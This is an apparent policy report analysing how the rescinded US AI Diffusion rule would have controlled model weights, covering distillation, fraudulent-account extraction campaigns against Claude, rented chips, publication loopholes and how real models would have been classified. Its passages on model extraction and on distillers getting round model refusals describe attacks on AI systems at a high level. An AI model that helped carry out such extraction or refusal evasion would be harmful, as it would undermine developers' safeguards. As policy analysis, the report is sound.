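A teacher can also help without writing the training data. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes four ways to exploit a stronger model. A developer can have it generate examples, extract its step-by-step reasoning, use it to clean other data, or have it grade the student's answers during reinforcement learning. The technical note clearly covers the first two. Cleaning data looks like curation, which BIS left out of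 the count, and it is debatable whether a grade is "data" that the student trains on.

Even a student model whose official count passed 10^26 operations might not have needed a license, because the control applied to moving weights, not to training or using them. A Chinese laboratory that trained a student in its own data center and kept the file there would not have exported, reexported or transferred anything. If it used chips outside US jurisdiction, the weights would not have been subject to the EAR. If it published the student, as DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories often do with their models, the exemption for published weights would have applied. The ten percent provision therefore did little to restrict the companies that American developers later accused.

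The obvious remaining way to intervene was to restrict access to the teacher model, but BIS had decided not to. According to CNAS, BIS does not consider API-based inference (running a model to answer remote queries) a "controlled item" under the EAR.

BIS knew that people could misuse such access. Its security conditions for weights stored abroad, as AGORA reproduces them, required operators to secure certain APIs "to prevent model extraction attacks", a term that can cover distillation. But the condition did not apply to a developer that served the whole world from Virginia, because that developer had not exported its weights. The accompanying limits on data rates were meant to keep anyone from copying out a weight file of perhaps 2 terabytes, and they would not have stopped distillation either. Four billion tokens of text can be enough to distill a strong model, and they take up about 16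 gigabytes, less than a hundredth of the size of that file.

### How much ability distillation transfers

DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, gave a public demonstration in January 2025, a week after the rule took effect. It released its reasoning model R1 along with several smaller models that it had made by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares their scores on AIME and MATH, which consist of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA, which tests graduate-level science:

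| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Largest Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Second largest | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Third largest | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Smallest | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

(R1 has many more weights in total than the 37 billion it uses for any one token.)

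Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 requires about 4 billion tokens of data. Training the largest student model on that much text takes about 7.7 × 10^20 operations, roughly 1/130,000 of the threshold in ECCN 4E091. DeepSeek owned R1 and had published its weights, so it wasn't evading anything, but the same method works on answers from a closed model.

The table shows how close the students came to their teacher, but not how much of their ability came from distillation, because the Qwen models could already do some mathematics. Epoch AI estimated that reaching the same scores without distillation would have taken several times as much initial training for GPQA and orders of magnitude more for MATH. This large difference suggests that any single benchmark is a poor guide to the gain. From broader evidence, which it calls patchy, Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a laboratory use several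 times less computation, but probably not ten times less. It adds that distilled models tend to be worse at recalling facts, and it would be surprised if a student a hundredth the size of its teacher kept the same range of abilities.

Other research is more favorable to distillation. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) concludes that it is a highly compute-efficient way to build powerful models. *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) cites a developer that got better results from distillation than from reinforcement learning, with about a tenth of the chip time. This is because a teacher can correct every token the student writes, whereas reinforcement learning may give one score for a whole attempt. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues worked out how to divide compute between teacher and student, and found distillation most worthwhile when a teacher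 already exists or will train many students.

A developer that distills from a rival's model does not have to pay to train a teacher model. However, the most efficient distillation methods use the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token, which closed APIs seldom provide in full. A developer that gets only finished text should expect smaller gains than one with its own teacher.

Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that distillation from closed models is becoming less important. He says it mostly helps at the start of post-training, the stage after initial training, by giving the model examples of good reasoning to imitate. Much filtering and reinforcement learning follows, and these steps now account for a larger share of the final performance than they used to. The strongest model is often not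 the best teacher. Lambert thinks distillation is most useful when a laboratory moves into a new field where it is far behind.

Epoch AI expects distillation to save much more for someone who wants only a narrow skill. This matters for the weight control because BIS worried about particular dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons. But developers try hardest to make their models refuse to answer questions on these subjects. A distiller has to get around these refusals, which someone who steals the weights can remove.

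### The accusations against Chinese laboratories

Suspicion of DeepSeek began before the rule came out. According to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Microsoft's security researchers reportedly noticed in late 2024 that someone was extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI developer accounts, possibly on DeepSeek's behalf.

Anthropic published much more specific accusations in February 2026. It reported that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude:

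| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|
| MiniMax | 13 million |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 |

CNAS cites Lambert's estimate that the exchanges totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens. It adds that when Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. OpenAI has also accused Chinese companies and described how their methods changed as it improved its defenses. Google reported more than 100,000 prompts in a single attempt to extract a model's reasoning, but did not explicitly name who was behind it.

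The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* found Chinese papers on distilling leading models and on avoiding detection, much of this work by researchers affiliated with the Chinese military, the defense industry and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It also describes the accusations made against Kimi K3 in July 2026, when Moonshot presented the model as a match for leading Western ones such as Claude Fable 5. Lambert replies that Fable 5 probably came out too late to have affected Kimi K3 as a teacher model.

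It is harder to establish how much the laboratories gained than how much they took. CNAS argues that it would be "a remarkable strategic error" for competitive companies to run such campaigns without gaining from them. This is a weak argument, because buying answers costs very little compared with training a leading model, so even a modest gain could justify it. CNAS concedes that a proper measurement would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. It also points out that Chinese models do relatively well on science and programming tests, which could be because they learned from American models or because their developers concentrated on useful skills.

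Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, doubts that distillation explains much of China's progress, because DeepSeek makes some of China's most powerful models but accounted for less than one percent of the exchanges. But if DeepSeek's exchanges were as long as the average in Lambert's estimate, they still totaled between 1.4 and 3.8 billion tokens, and the upper figure is close to what Epoch AI thinks is enough to distill R1. A dataset that size could help a good deal with a narrow skill, though it would hardly account for a whole frontier model.

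Sokhansanj is more convincing on the law. A distiller doesn't break into the developer's systems or copy its weights, and any paying customer could generally get the kind of answers it collects. The practice is also common. Elon Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that his company, xAI, had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and that AI companies generally distill one another's models. The clearest violations are using false identities and trying to get around bans, which fall under computer-crime law, not export controls. The AI Diffusion rule would have given prosecutors no additional grounds for a case, and Congress and the executive branch took up distillation separately in 2026.

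### Training on rented chips

A foreign company could also have trained its own model on an American cloud provider's chips. An article in the National Law Review traces this concern to October 2023, when BIS acknowledged that its chip controls did not cover rented computing, which it worried China might use to undermine them. BIS responded in the AI Diffusion rule by adding red flag 28, for providers in the United States, to its "Know Your Customer" guidance.

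In an example from BIS, an American provider supplies clusters of advanced chips to train a model for a separate AI developer, the US subsidiary of a corporation headquartered outside the listed destinations. The provider hands over the weights when training is finished. Giving a file to a company in the same country is not normally an export, so the provider needs no license. But the subsidiary might then send the weights to its parent, which is an export and requires a license. BIS saw a "substantial risk" of this, so the provider had to ask about the customer's export plans.

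Red flag 28 did not forbid the training, so the National Law Review article goes too far in describing the rule as an attempt to prohibit Chinese AI developers from renting computing power in this way. A customer could answer, perhaps truthfully, that it would keep the weights in the United States. The subsidiary could store the model in Virginia and let its parent query it from abroad, which would give the parent the model's abilities without exporting the weights.

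A customer could also split the training between providers. Suppose one provider trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, and the customer takes the weights to another provider for 5 × 10^25 more. Only the second provider handles a controlled model, and it may not know this unless the customer discloses the earlier training.

Giving the weights to the subsidiary's foreign engineers would be a deemed export, but BIS's waiver for permanent employees covers companies headquartered in a listed destination "or" with an ultimate parent there. Read literally, the "or" means that a subsidiary headquartered in California qualifies, whatever country its parent is in. BIS probably did not intend this, since it went by the ultimate parent in most of the rule.

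The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was stricter about chips rented out abroad than about those in the United States. Buyers that received advanced chips under License Exception AIA had to certify that they would not rent them out to train controlled models for companies from unlisted countries, and vetted data-center operators faced a similar ban. An American provider could thus host training at home that BIS would not allow in its vetted data center in Brazil. This difference makes some sense, because weights in the United States still have to cross a border before an export violation occurs, but enforcement then relies on someone noticing when they do. In later guidance, BIS warned that Americans who knowingly support the training of models for companies headquartered in China may need authorization.

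### Publication as an exit

A developer that could not get an export license could publish its weights instead, and BIS deliberately allowed this. The exemption seems to have been permanent, since Note 1 covers weights that "have been" published and nothing in it suggests that they come back under control if the developer later takes the file down.

A developer could also have avoided the control on weights it kept private by first publishing an intermediate model, which would restart Note 1's allowance for additional training. Suppose a published model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train, and the floor in Note 2 is low enough for the fixed limit of 2.5 × 10^25 to apply. If a company adds 5 × 10^25 operations of training in private, the resulting model is controlled. If it instead adds half of that, publishes the result, and then adds the other half in private, the final model derives from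 a published one with 2.5 × 10^25 operations of additional training. On the most natural reading of Note 1, this final model is not controlled, although it has had the same training as the controlled one.

The exemption requires only "a model" with published weights, and the intermediate version is one, although BIS could have objected that the final model also derives from the original published one, with 5 × 10^25 operations added since. The policy behind Note 1 also supports this reading, because an adversary can download the intermediate version, which leaves only the last round of training to protect.

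A developer that started from scratch could also use the reset. It could pre-train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and publish it. If officials also set the floor at 2 × 10^26, the developer could then privately add 25 percent more training (5 × 10^25 operations) and export the finished model without a license. The private training would be a fifth of the total, but it could account for much of the model's value.

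Few companies would have done this just to avoid a license. CNAS puts the cost of large training runs in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and competitors would get four-fifths of the training for free and could add a final round of their own. The developer could not prevent this with a strict license, because weights that others may not redistribute don't count as published. A company that mainly wanted to serve foreign customers could use an API or License Exception AIA without publishing its weights. By April 2026, Epoch AI saw signs that even Meta and Alibaba, two of the best-known publishers of open models, were moving toward closed releases.

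However, the older a model is, the less its developer loses by publishing the weights. A developer might lose little by publishing last year's model and then building on it. A government that wanted a national model to spread, or a laboratory that published its weights anyway to win users, would have given up little or nothing by taking this route.

### Could BIS have checked?

A company that decided its model was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations did not have to file anything, and one that asked BIS to classify its model would have supplied the operation count itself. BIS could have asked to see training logs, the best evidence of what a developer did, but it would first have needed a reason to investigate.

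BIS could have used chip counts to estimate the most computing an operator could have done. Vetted operators had to report their advanced chips twice a year, keep records for five years and cooperate with audits. Ten thousand chips, each performing a quadrillion operations per second, can do at most about 3.2 × 10^26 operations in a year, so an operator with a tenth as many could not have trained a controlled model from scratch in that time. For an operator with enough chips to train one, the count would have been much weaker evidence. Epoch AI reports that AI laboratories spend most of their computing budgets on experiments, and a dishonest developer could have passed off part of a training run as experimentation.

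Officials also could not have used a model's abilities to work out how much computation its training took. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and speculatively guesses that o1, the OpenAI model DeepSeek was trying to match, took ten times as many. If two comparable models can differ that much, a surprisingly good score doesn't prove that the developer underreported the operations it used.

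A model's ancestry is easier to investigate, at least when its weights come from another model's. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* discusses two kinds of technique. Tests of a model's "heritage" look for signs that it descends from a known model. For instance, light fine-tuning leaves most weights close to their original values, whereas two independently trained models would not match in this way. A developer can also hide a pattern, called a watermark, in its model's weights and later check a suspicious file for it.

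The UK AI Security Institute compares these methods to fingerprinting in criminal forensics. They are useful even though people can circumvent them with some effort, and the main obstacle is getting the platforms that distribute models to adopt them. Under the AI Diffusion rule, they would have helped most in exposing a company that fine-tuned a controlled model and passed it off as its own or as the descendant of a published one. BIS would generally have needed the company's file to compare the weights. A match would not have shown how much training the company had added, which decided most cases under Note 1.

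A distilled student shares no weights with its teacher, so comparing their files does not reveal the distillation, though the student's behavior may show traces of it. Lambert notes that some Chinese models say they are Claude, and attributes this to training on Claude's outputs. But a careful developer can filter such sentences out of the training data, and a model that was not deliberately distilled from Claude may have learned them from text that people posted online. Even from a genuine trace, BIS could not have determined whether the teacher's outputs made up nine or eleven percent of the training.

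## How would the rule have classified real models?

Based on the best available figures, only the largest closed models would have needed a license. Most other well-known models had published weights, fewer than 10^26 training operations, or both. The figures are often rough because AI laboratories usually keep their training totals secret from competitors, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026).

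Unless otherwise noted, the table classifies Grok-3 as of its release in February 2025 and the other models as of December 2026. "Heading" means the first line of ECCN 4E091, which sets the threshold of 10^26 operations.

| Model | Original or base training | Added training | Outcome | Deciding provision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 (xAI, closed) | More than 10^26 in total | Included | Controlled | Heading |
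| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic, closed) | Perhaps 3 × 10^26 in total | Included | Controlled at release, disputable since November 2026 | Heading, then Note 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic, closed) | Probably under 10^26 in total | Included | Probably free | Heading |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, published) | 3.8 × 10^25 | None | Free | Heading |
| Closed fine-tune of Llama 3.1 405B on 10 billion tokens | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^22 | Free | Heading |
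| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot, published) | Perhaps 2 × 10^25 | Unknown | Free | Note 1, as published weights |
| Composer 2 (Cursor, closed, built on Kimi K2.5) | Perhaps 6 × 10^24 | Unknown | Almost certainly free | Heading |

Note 1's limit on additional training doesn't decide any of these cases. The limit could matter only for a published base that took more than 7.5 × 10^25 operations to train, and the bases in the table are probably all smaller.

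### How far off the estimates could be

Epoch AI expects a training compute estimate in its database to be within a factor of 3 of the true value if it is labeled "confident", 10 if "likely" and about 31 if "speculative", each with 90 percent probability. For a "likely" estimate of 3 × 10^26 operations, the true value could therefore be between 3 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^27, a range too wide to determine whether the model is over the threshold.

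An outsider could easily have misclassified Claude Opus. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on backslashN's post, had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 operations. After Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of its models that year had used less than 10^26, he concluded that Opus 4.5 through 4.8 were probably below that level. If his first guess had been right, the rule would have controlled them.

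A developer applying the rule to its own model would have had the training records. Classification would have been harder when it involved someone else's base model or training data, or the floor in Note 2 (the number of operations needed to match the best published model).

### The closed models above the threshold

Grok-3 was the first model in Epoch AI's data with an estimated total above 10^26 operations. xAI released it about a month after the AI Diffusion rule took effect, so the generation of models that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was waiting for arrived before the compliance date.

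Note 2 would not have exempted Grok-3. The strongest published model at the time was probably DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, by Epoch AI's estimate. Even if matching it with published methods had taken ten times as many operations, the floor would have been only 4 × 10^25.

The figure for Claude Fable 5 has much weaker support. Nesov uses 3 × 10^26 as a working assumption, which Anthropic's disclosure does not rule out. If he is roughly right, Fable 5 would have been controlled when Anthropic released it in June 2026. Whether it would have stayed controlled depends on Note 2.

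### Llama and its fine-tunes

The rule would not have controlled the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, even without an exemption, because the model's training compute of 3.8 × 10^25 operations is well under the threshold. Whether the Llama license meets the EAR's definition of "published" therefore doesn't affect the model's classification.

The same goes for a company that fine-tunes the model and keeps the result private. By the rule's formula, training all 405 billion weights on 10 billion tokens takes 2.4 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of what Meta used. To reach 10^26 operations, the company would have to train the model on about 25 trillion more tokens, whereas Meta's own total corresponds to less than 16 trillion.

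### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Kimi K3.1 Pro led the published models in December 2026. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes it as a version of Moonshot's Kimi K3 with further training and 3 trillion weights. Note 1 exempts the weights because Moonshot published them, however many operations their training took. The exemption applies even if Moonshot trained the Kimi K3 family on Claude's outputs, as its accusers say.

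An estimate of the total is still useful for working out the floor in Note 2. The earlier Kimi K2.5 is a "mixture of experts", which means it uses only some of its weights, about 3 percent, for each token. If Kimi K3 uses the same share, about 92 billion of its weights are active for each token. If it was also trained on 40 trillion tokens, the training took about 2.2 × 10^25 operations. Both assumptions could easily be wrong, but the total would have to be more than four times as high to reach the threshold.

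Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026, and published the weights on November 4. For those 12 days it was a closed model built on a published one. If Moonshot had trained it on US-controlled chips, the foreign direct product rule could have applied. Even then, the weights would have been controlled only if total training compute had reached 10^26 operations and the new training had exceeded Note 1's limit, which was at least 2.5 × 10^25 operations.

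### Composer 2

Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool, built its closed model Composer 2 on Moonshot's published Kimi K2.5. This was a large training project, unlike a hospital's light fine-tune. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor first continued pre-training on a large collection of data, mostly code, and then used large-scale reinforcement learning on programming tasks.

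Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion weights but uses only 32 billion for each token. If Moonshot trained it on 30 trillion tokens, the base took about 5.8 × 10^24 operations. Using all 1.04 trillion weights in the formula would give 1.9 × 10^26 and wrongly put the base alone over the threshold. Under the technical note, the relevant figure is the number of operations that training actually required, and Epoch AI likewise counts only the active weights in such models.

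With a base that small, Cursor could have added about 9.4 × 10^25 operations before the total reached 10^26. That is 16 times the operations used to train the base, or enough for ordinary training on about 490 trillion tokens. If Cursor's training took three times as many operations as Moonshot's, the total would be about 2.3 × 10^25, less than a quarter of the threshold, and Cursor's share would also be within Note 1's fixed limit.

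The rule would therefore almost certainly not have controlled Composer 2, even though the model performed close to the best coding models of the time in Cursor's testing. It scored 61.7 on Terminal-Bench, a public test of work at a computer's command line.

Note 1 also did not distinguish between American and Chinese base models. Cursor's reliance on a Chinese one later became a political problem. Faisal (2026), in *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models*, reports that the company told two House committees it would explore phasing such models out. Doing so would have made the AI Diffusion rule less favorable to Cursor, unless the company switched to another published base model. NextBigFuture's *XAI and Cursor Strategy to Catch Up and Beat Anthropic in Coding* (2026) describes a Cursor model trained from scratch with 10 to 20 times the computing power. If that meant 10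 to 20 times the total in the example above, training the new model would have taken between 2.3 × 10^26 and 4.6 × 10^26 operations, and Note 1 would not have protected it.

### Most Claude models were below the threshold

Based on Anthropic's disclosure, the heading alone would probably have exempted most of the Claude models released in 2026 from the license requirement under ECCN 4E091. Anthropic could then have given their weights to a Brazilian bank, for example, without that license.

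Nesov speculates that Anthropic made Opus 4.8 partly by distilling a larger model, Mythos 5. If more than ten percent of Opus 4.8's training operations used Mythos 5's unpublished outputs, the operations used to train Mythos 5 would also count toward Opus 4.8's total. Opus 4.8 could then exceed 10^26 operations by BIS's count but not by Anthropic's.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, concluded that a threshold of 10^26 may miss capable models. IT之家 reports that Anthropic has recommended 10^25 for regulating large developers since June 2026, and that McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because it trains more efficiently. He was discussing the regulation of AI developers in general, not export licenses, but lowering the rule's threshold to 10^25 would have changed the classifications considerably.

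If BIS had set the threshold at 10^25 and reduced Note 1's fixed limit in proportion, to 2.5 × 10^24, the closed Llama fine-tune would have needed an exemption, so the wording of Meta's license would have mattered. In the example where Cursor did three-quarters of the training, Composer 2's total of 2.3 × 10^25 would have exceeded the new threshold, and the added training would have exceeded the new fixed limit. Composer 2 would then have been controlled if the floor in Note 2 were 2 × 10^25, but not if it were 3 × 10^25. A lower threshold would have caught more of the capable models, but exporters would have depended much more on the Note 2 floor, which BIS never published.

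### What Note 2 would have exempted in December 2026

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between published and closed models in days. For each published model, he looked up the first publicly available closed model with at least the same score on an index that combines many tests. On December 3, 2026, the scores were:

| Model | Weights | Score | When a closed model first reached that score |
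|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | 368 | Fable 5.2 was the leader |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Published | 337 | 93 days earlier (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| Amazon Ergo | Published | 323 | 177 days earlier (Claude Fable 5) |

BIS's explanation of Note 2, which compares capability directly, would have exempted every closed model that scored below 337 on this index. That includes Fable 5, since Raschka's method identifies Fable 5.1 as the first closed model to reach that score. Fable 5 would have become exempt on November 4, when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, about five months after Fable 5's release. Fable 5.1 and 5.2 would still have been controlled if training them took 10^26 operations or more. No publicly available closed model older than 93 days would have needed a license.

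Note 2 compares operations instead, and the result depends on how the floor is estimated. One approach starts from Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Moonshot needed about 2 × 10^25 operations for that model, and published methods were about as efficient as its own, the floor was far below 10^26 operations. Note 2 would then have exempted only models that the heading already left uncontrolled, and Fable 5 would have remained controlled.

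Nesov's guesses about Claude lead to a much higher floor. He suggests that training a model as good as Fable 5 would take about 3 × 10^26 operations with the methods Anthropic had when it trained Fable 5, or 10^26 with improvements Anthropic later made privately. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores higher than Fable 5, so if published methods were no better than Anthropic's older ones, the floor would be above 3 × 10^26 and Fable 5 would be exempt after all.

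The two estimates differ by a factor of about 15, and the threshold lies between them. Errors in the guesses could explain much of the gap, and distillation could explain some of it. BIS would have had to resolve the question before an exporter could rely on the text, and the answer could have changed with the next published model.

Two different measures give similar estimates of the overall gap. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete, and cites an average of about 4 months on Epoch AI's index. But *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against using one fixed set of tests to compare models across several years, because every test reflects the period in which it was made. An official list of benchmarks for Note 2 would therefore have needed regular replacement.

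The gap in a dangerous skill can also be larger than the average gap. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that published models were six to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity. A four-month-old closed model could have been exempt under BIS's explanation because it scored lower overall than Kimi K3.1 Pro, even if it was well ahead of every published model at finding and exploiting software flaws. BIS had named offensive cyber operations as one of its reasons for controlling weights.

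Raschka counts only models that the public could use, and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Those unreleased models would have been the most likely to remain subject to export controls, since no published model had matched them. A foreign government would also most want to steal their weights.

### Was 25 percent still a small amount of extra training?

When BIS wrote the rule, a limit of 25 percent left plenty of room for ordinary fine-tuning. Later training has since become much more important to what models can do. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss, which reflects only the initial training, but their scores on Anthropic's capability index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 149 on the same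 index, compared with 137 for GPT-4.5, which had the better pretraining result. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic did not test all the models under the same settings. It also doesn't measure how many operations the gains in capability took.

Cursor's experiments support the same conclusion. Reinforcement learning improved both Composer 2's average result and its best result over several attempts at the same task. Greater consistency alone should have raised the average without changing the best result much. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* concludes that the model was also learning to solve more problems. In a test on a smaller model, Cursor found that continued pre-training on code made later reinforcement learning more effective, so a company can gain more from doing both than from doing either alone.

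None of this establishes that later training now typically uses more than a quarter as much computing power as the original training. Initial training has also kept improving. Radar Digital reports that the evaluation group METR estimates OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that laboratories disclose how they allocate their computing power. Such figures would help, but BIS would have needed the ratio for each model, which a company-wide split would not give.

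For models built on published weights, a larger share of later training would have made surprisingly little difference in 2026, because the bases were small compared with the threshold. If the floor was no higher than 10^26 operations, a company could add 16 times the original training to a base like Kimi K2.5, or 1.6 times to Llama 3.1 405B, before the rule controlled the resulting model. The allowance shrinks to a quarter of the original training only at a base of 10^26 operations. A project like Composer 2 would easily exceed that allowance if Cursor kept the same ratio of later to original training on a base that large.

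The separate 25 percent limit for vetted data centers would have restricted operators sooner, because it had no alternative limit set at a fixed amount. They could easily have adapted a controlled model to a customer's documents, but could not have added a second stage of training as large as the first.

The "original" training may also have been hard to identify. Nesov thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic keep pre-training existing models between releases, and guesses that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5 with more training. If BIS had treated Fable 5.2 as a new original, the operator's allowance would have grown with each release. If BIS had counted from Fable 5, Anthropic's own updates might have used up the allowance before the operator began.

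## Why was the rule rescinded, and what was its legal status afterwards?

None of these classifications ever had practical consequences, because the Commerce Department announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the AI Diffusion rule. It told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule in the meantime. The rule stayed in the regulations until November 19, 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed ECCN 4E091 and most of the rest of the text.

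### The stated reasons

The department announced its decision in a press release dated May 12, 2025, in the PDF version and May 13 on the web page. Most law firms use the later date. Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary of Commerce who heads BIS, said in a statement that the Trump administration rejected its predecessor's "ill-conceived and counterproductive AI policies" (The Washington Times, 2025).

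The department argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and, in the law firm Steptoe's summary, undermined diplomatic relations, particularly with the countries it put in a second tier. BIS also called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a "much simpler" one, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

The department did not connect any of these complaints to model weights. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) noted that the actions announced that day dealt with chips and did not address closed weights. Weeks later, Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* told clients it was still unclear whether BIS meant to drop the weight control or bring it back in another form.

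Some of the reasons nevertheless fit the weight control, and the diplomatic complaint arguably applies more to it than to the chip controls. A Polish company could have bought advanced chips until Poland's quota ran out, but its application for a controlled model's weights would have faced a presumption of denial. The complaint about complexity is also fair. BIS had published three accounts of how it would review applications for weights and two versions of the limit in Note 1, and had never said what the floor in Note 2 was. But these were reasons to rewrite the provisions, which BIS could have done because it had issued them as an interim final rule.

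The argument about innovation is weaker. Very few models had reached 10^26 operations by May 2025, and their developers could serve foreign customers through an API without a license. The rule would have mainly burdened developers that wanted to send the weights themselves abroad.

### Objections and defenses

The loudest critics were companies that sold chips or computing power. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, opposed the rule as soon as BIS announced it. According to TechRound, a technology news site, chip designers and cloud companies lobbied for months and warned that delays in getting American parts would drive customers to Chinese suppliers. Morrison Foerster similarly writes that critics considered the restrictions too broad and expected foreign competitors to fill the gap and eventually catch up. US partners and allies also protested.

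This argument about lost customers is strongest for chips, because a buyer that cannot get American chips may have to buy Chinese ones or go without. A foreign company that was refused a closed model's weights could still have queried the model over the internet, or downloaded a published model if it needed one on its own machines. That published model might well have been Chinese, so the critics' worry also applies to weights, but American developers of closed models seldom offered their weights to customers anyway.

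Gayed (2026) was one of the few critics to single out the weight control, in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investment newsletter that recommends Nvidia's shares. He calls the policing of weights on servers around the world "a classic central-planning overreach" and writes that it drove allied governments to negotiate with other hardware suppliers. He gives no example of a government that did so because of the weight control, and the chip quotas would be a much more obvious cause.

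Steptoe reports that some AI companies had publicly supported the rule, and The Washington Times reports that Anthropic urged stronger controls on advanced chips. The press release contained no response to BIS's original argument for controlling weights, which was that a single leak would be irreversible. Jenner & Block observed that the concerns behind the rule were still as relevant as before.

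The administration probably rescinded the rule because of chip sales. According to Morrison Foerster, several news outlets noted that the announcement coincided with President Trump's visit to the United Arab Emirates and a plan for a huge AI campus there, which reportedly involved exporting hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. The rule's quota would have applied to the Emirates because they were not a listed destination. The timing is consistent with an interest in hardware sales, though it does not prove that motive.

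The Commerce Department announced the rescission while the docket for public comments, BIS-2025-0001, was still open. The official record of the rule shows 67 comments in the docket (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Most of the rule was about chips, so the total doesn't indicate how much of the criticism concerned weights, fine-tuning or open models.

### Announcing, declining to enforce and repealing

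The press release did not change a word of the EAR. An agency can back away from a rule in several ways, and each leaves exporters in a different position:

| What BIS did | Date | Effect on the EAR's text | Effect on exporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced a rescission | May 2025 | None | They learned what BIS planned |
| Declined to enforce the rule | May 2025 | None | They could expect no penalty while the policy lasted |
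| Published an amendment in the Federal Register | November 19, 2026 | Removed the weight control | The license requirement ended |

Law firms gave different advice about the period in between. In May 2025, Baker McKenzie wrote that the regulations "remain unchanged" but that ECCN 4E091 had "effectively been removed". It was describing what BIS was likely to do rather than what the law required. A year later, Pillsbury warned that the rule was still legally in effect and that exporters of covered weights should keep checking their transactions against it.

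Suppose that in August 2025 an American developer gave a Brazilian bank the weights of a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. No exemption applied, so the rule's text required a license. BIS would not have pursued a developer without one, but the government has five years to bring a case, so a later administration could in theory have acted until August 2030. General Prohibition 10 of the EAR, which forbids storing, using or servicing an item known to have been exported illegally, could also have applied to a cloud company that hosted the bank's copy.

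The developer would have had a good defense because it had relied on the government's announcement. The risk was small, but it arose because BIS made that announcement without publishing a formal notice. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes two other rules that BIS handled formally in 2025. In September, BIS published a repeal of most of its recent controls on civilian firearms. It then published a one-year suspension of the Affiliates Rule, which had extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to their subsidiaries, and later extended the suspension to January 2027 in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). A similar short notice, which BIS could have published without first asking for comments, would have settled the status of the weight control.

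### The dispute over non-enforcement

In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether the rescission was itself a rule. The question matters because the Congressional Review Act of 1996 requires an agency to send a new rule to both houses of Congress and to GAO before it can take effect. Congress then has a limited time to reject the rule by a special procedure.

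GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), issued a year to the day after the date on the PDF, treats the two parts of the press release separately. The planned rescission was not yet ready for review, because the department had begun it but had not taken the steps needed to finish. The order not to enforce the rule was final, applied to everyone and changed what companies had to do, so the department should have sent it to Congress.

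The Commerce Department argued that the release was only a first step and therefore not a final action, citing a test that courts use to decide whether someone can sue an agency. GAO replied that the test has no bearing on Congress's right to review rules, and that the order was not a draft or part of any process that might change it.

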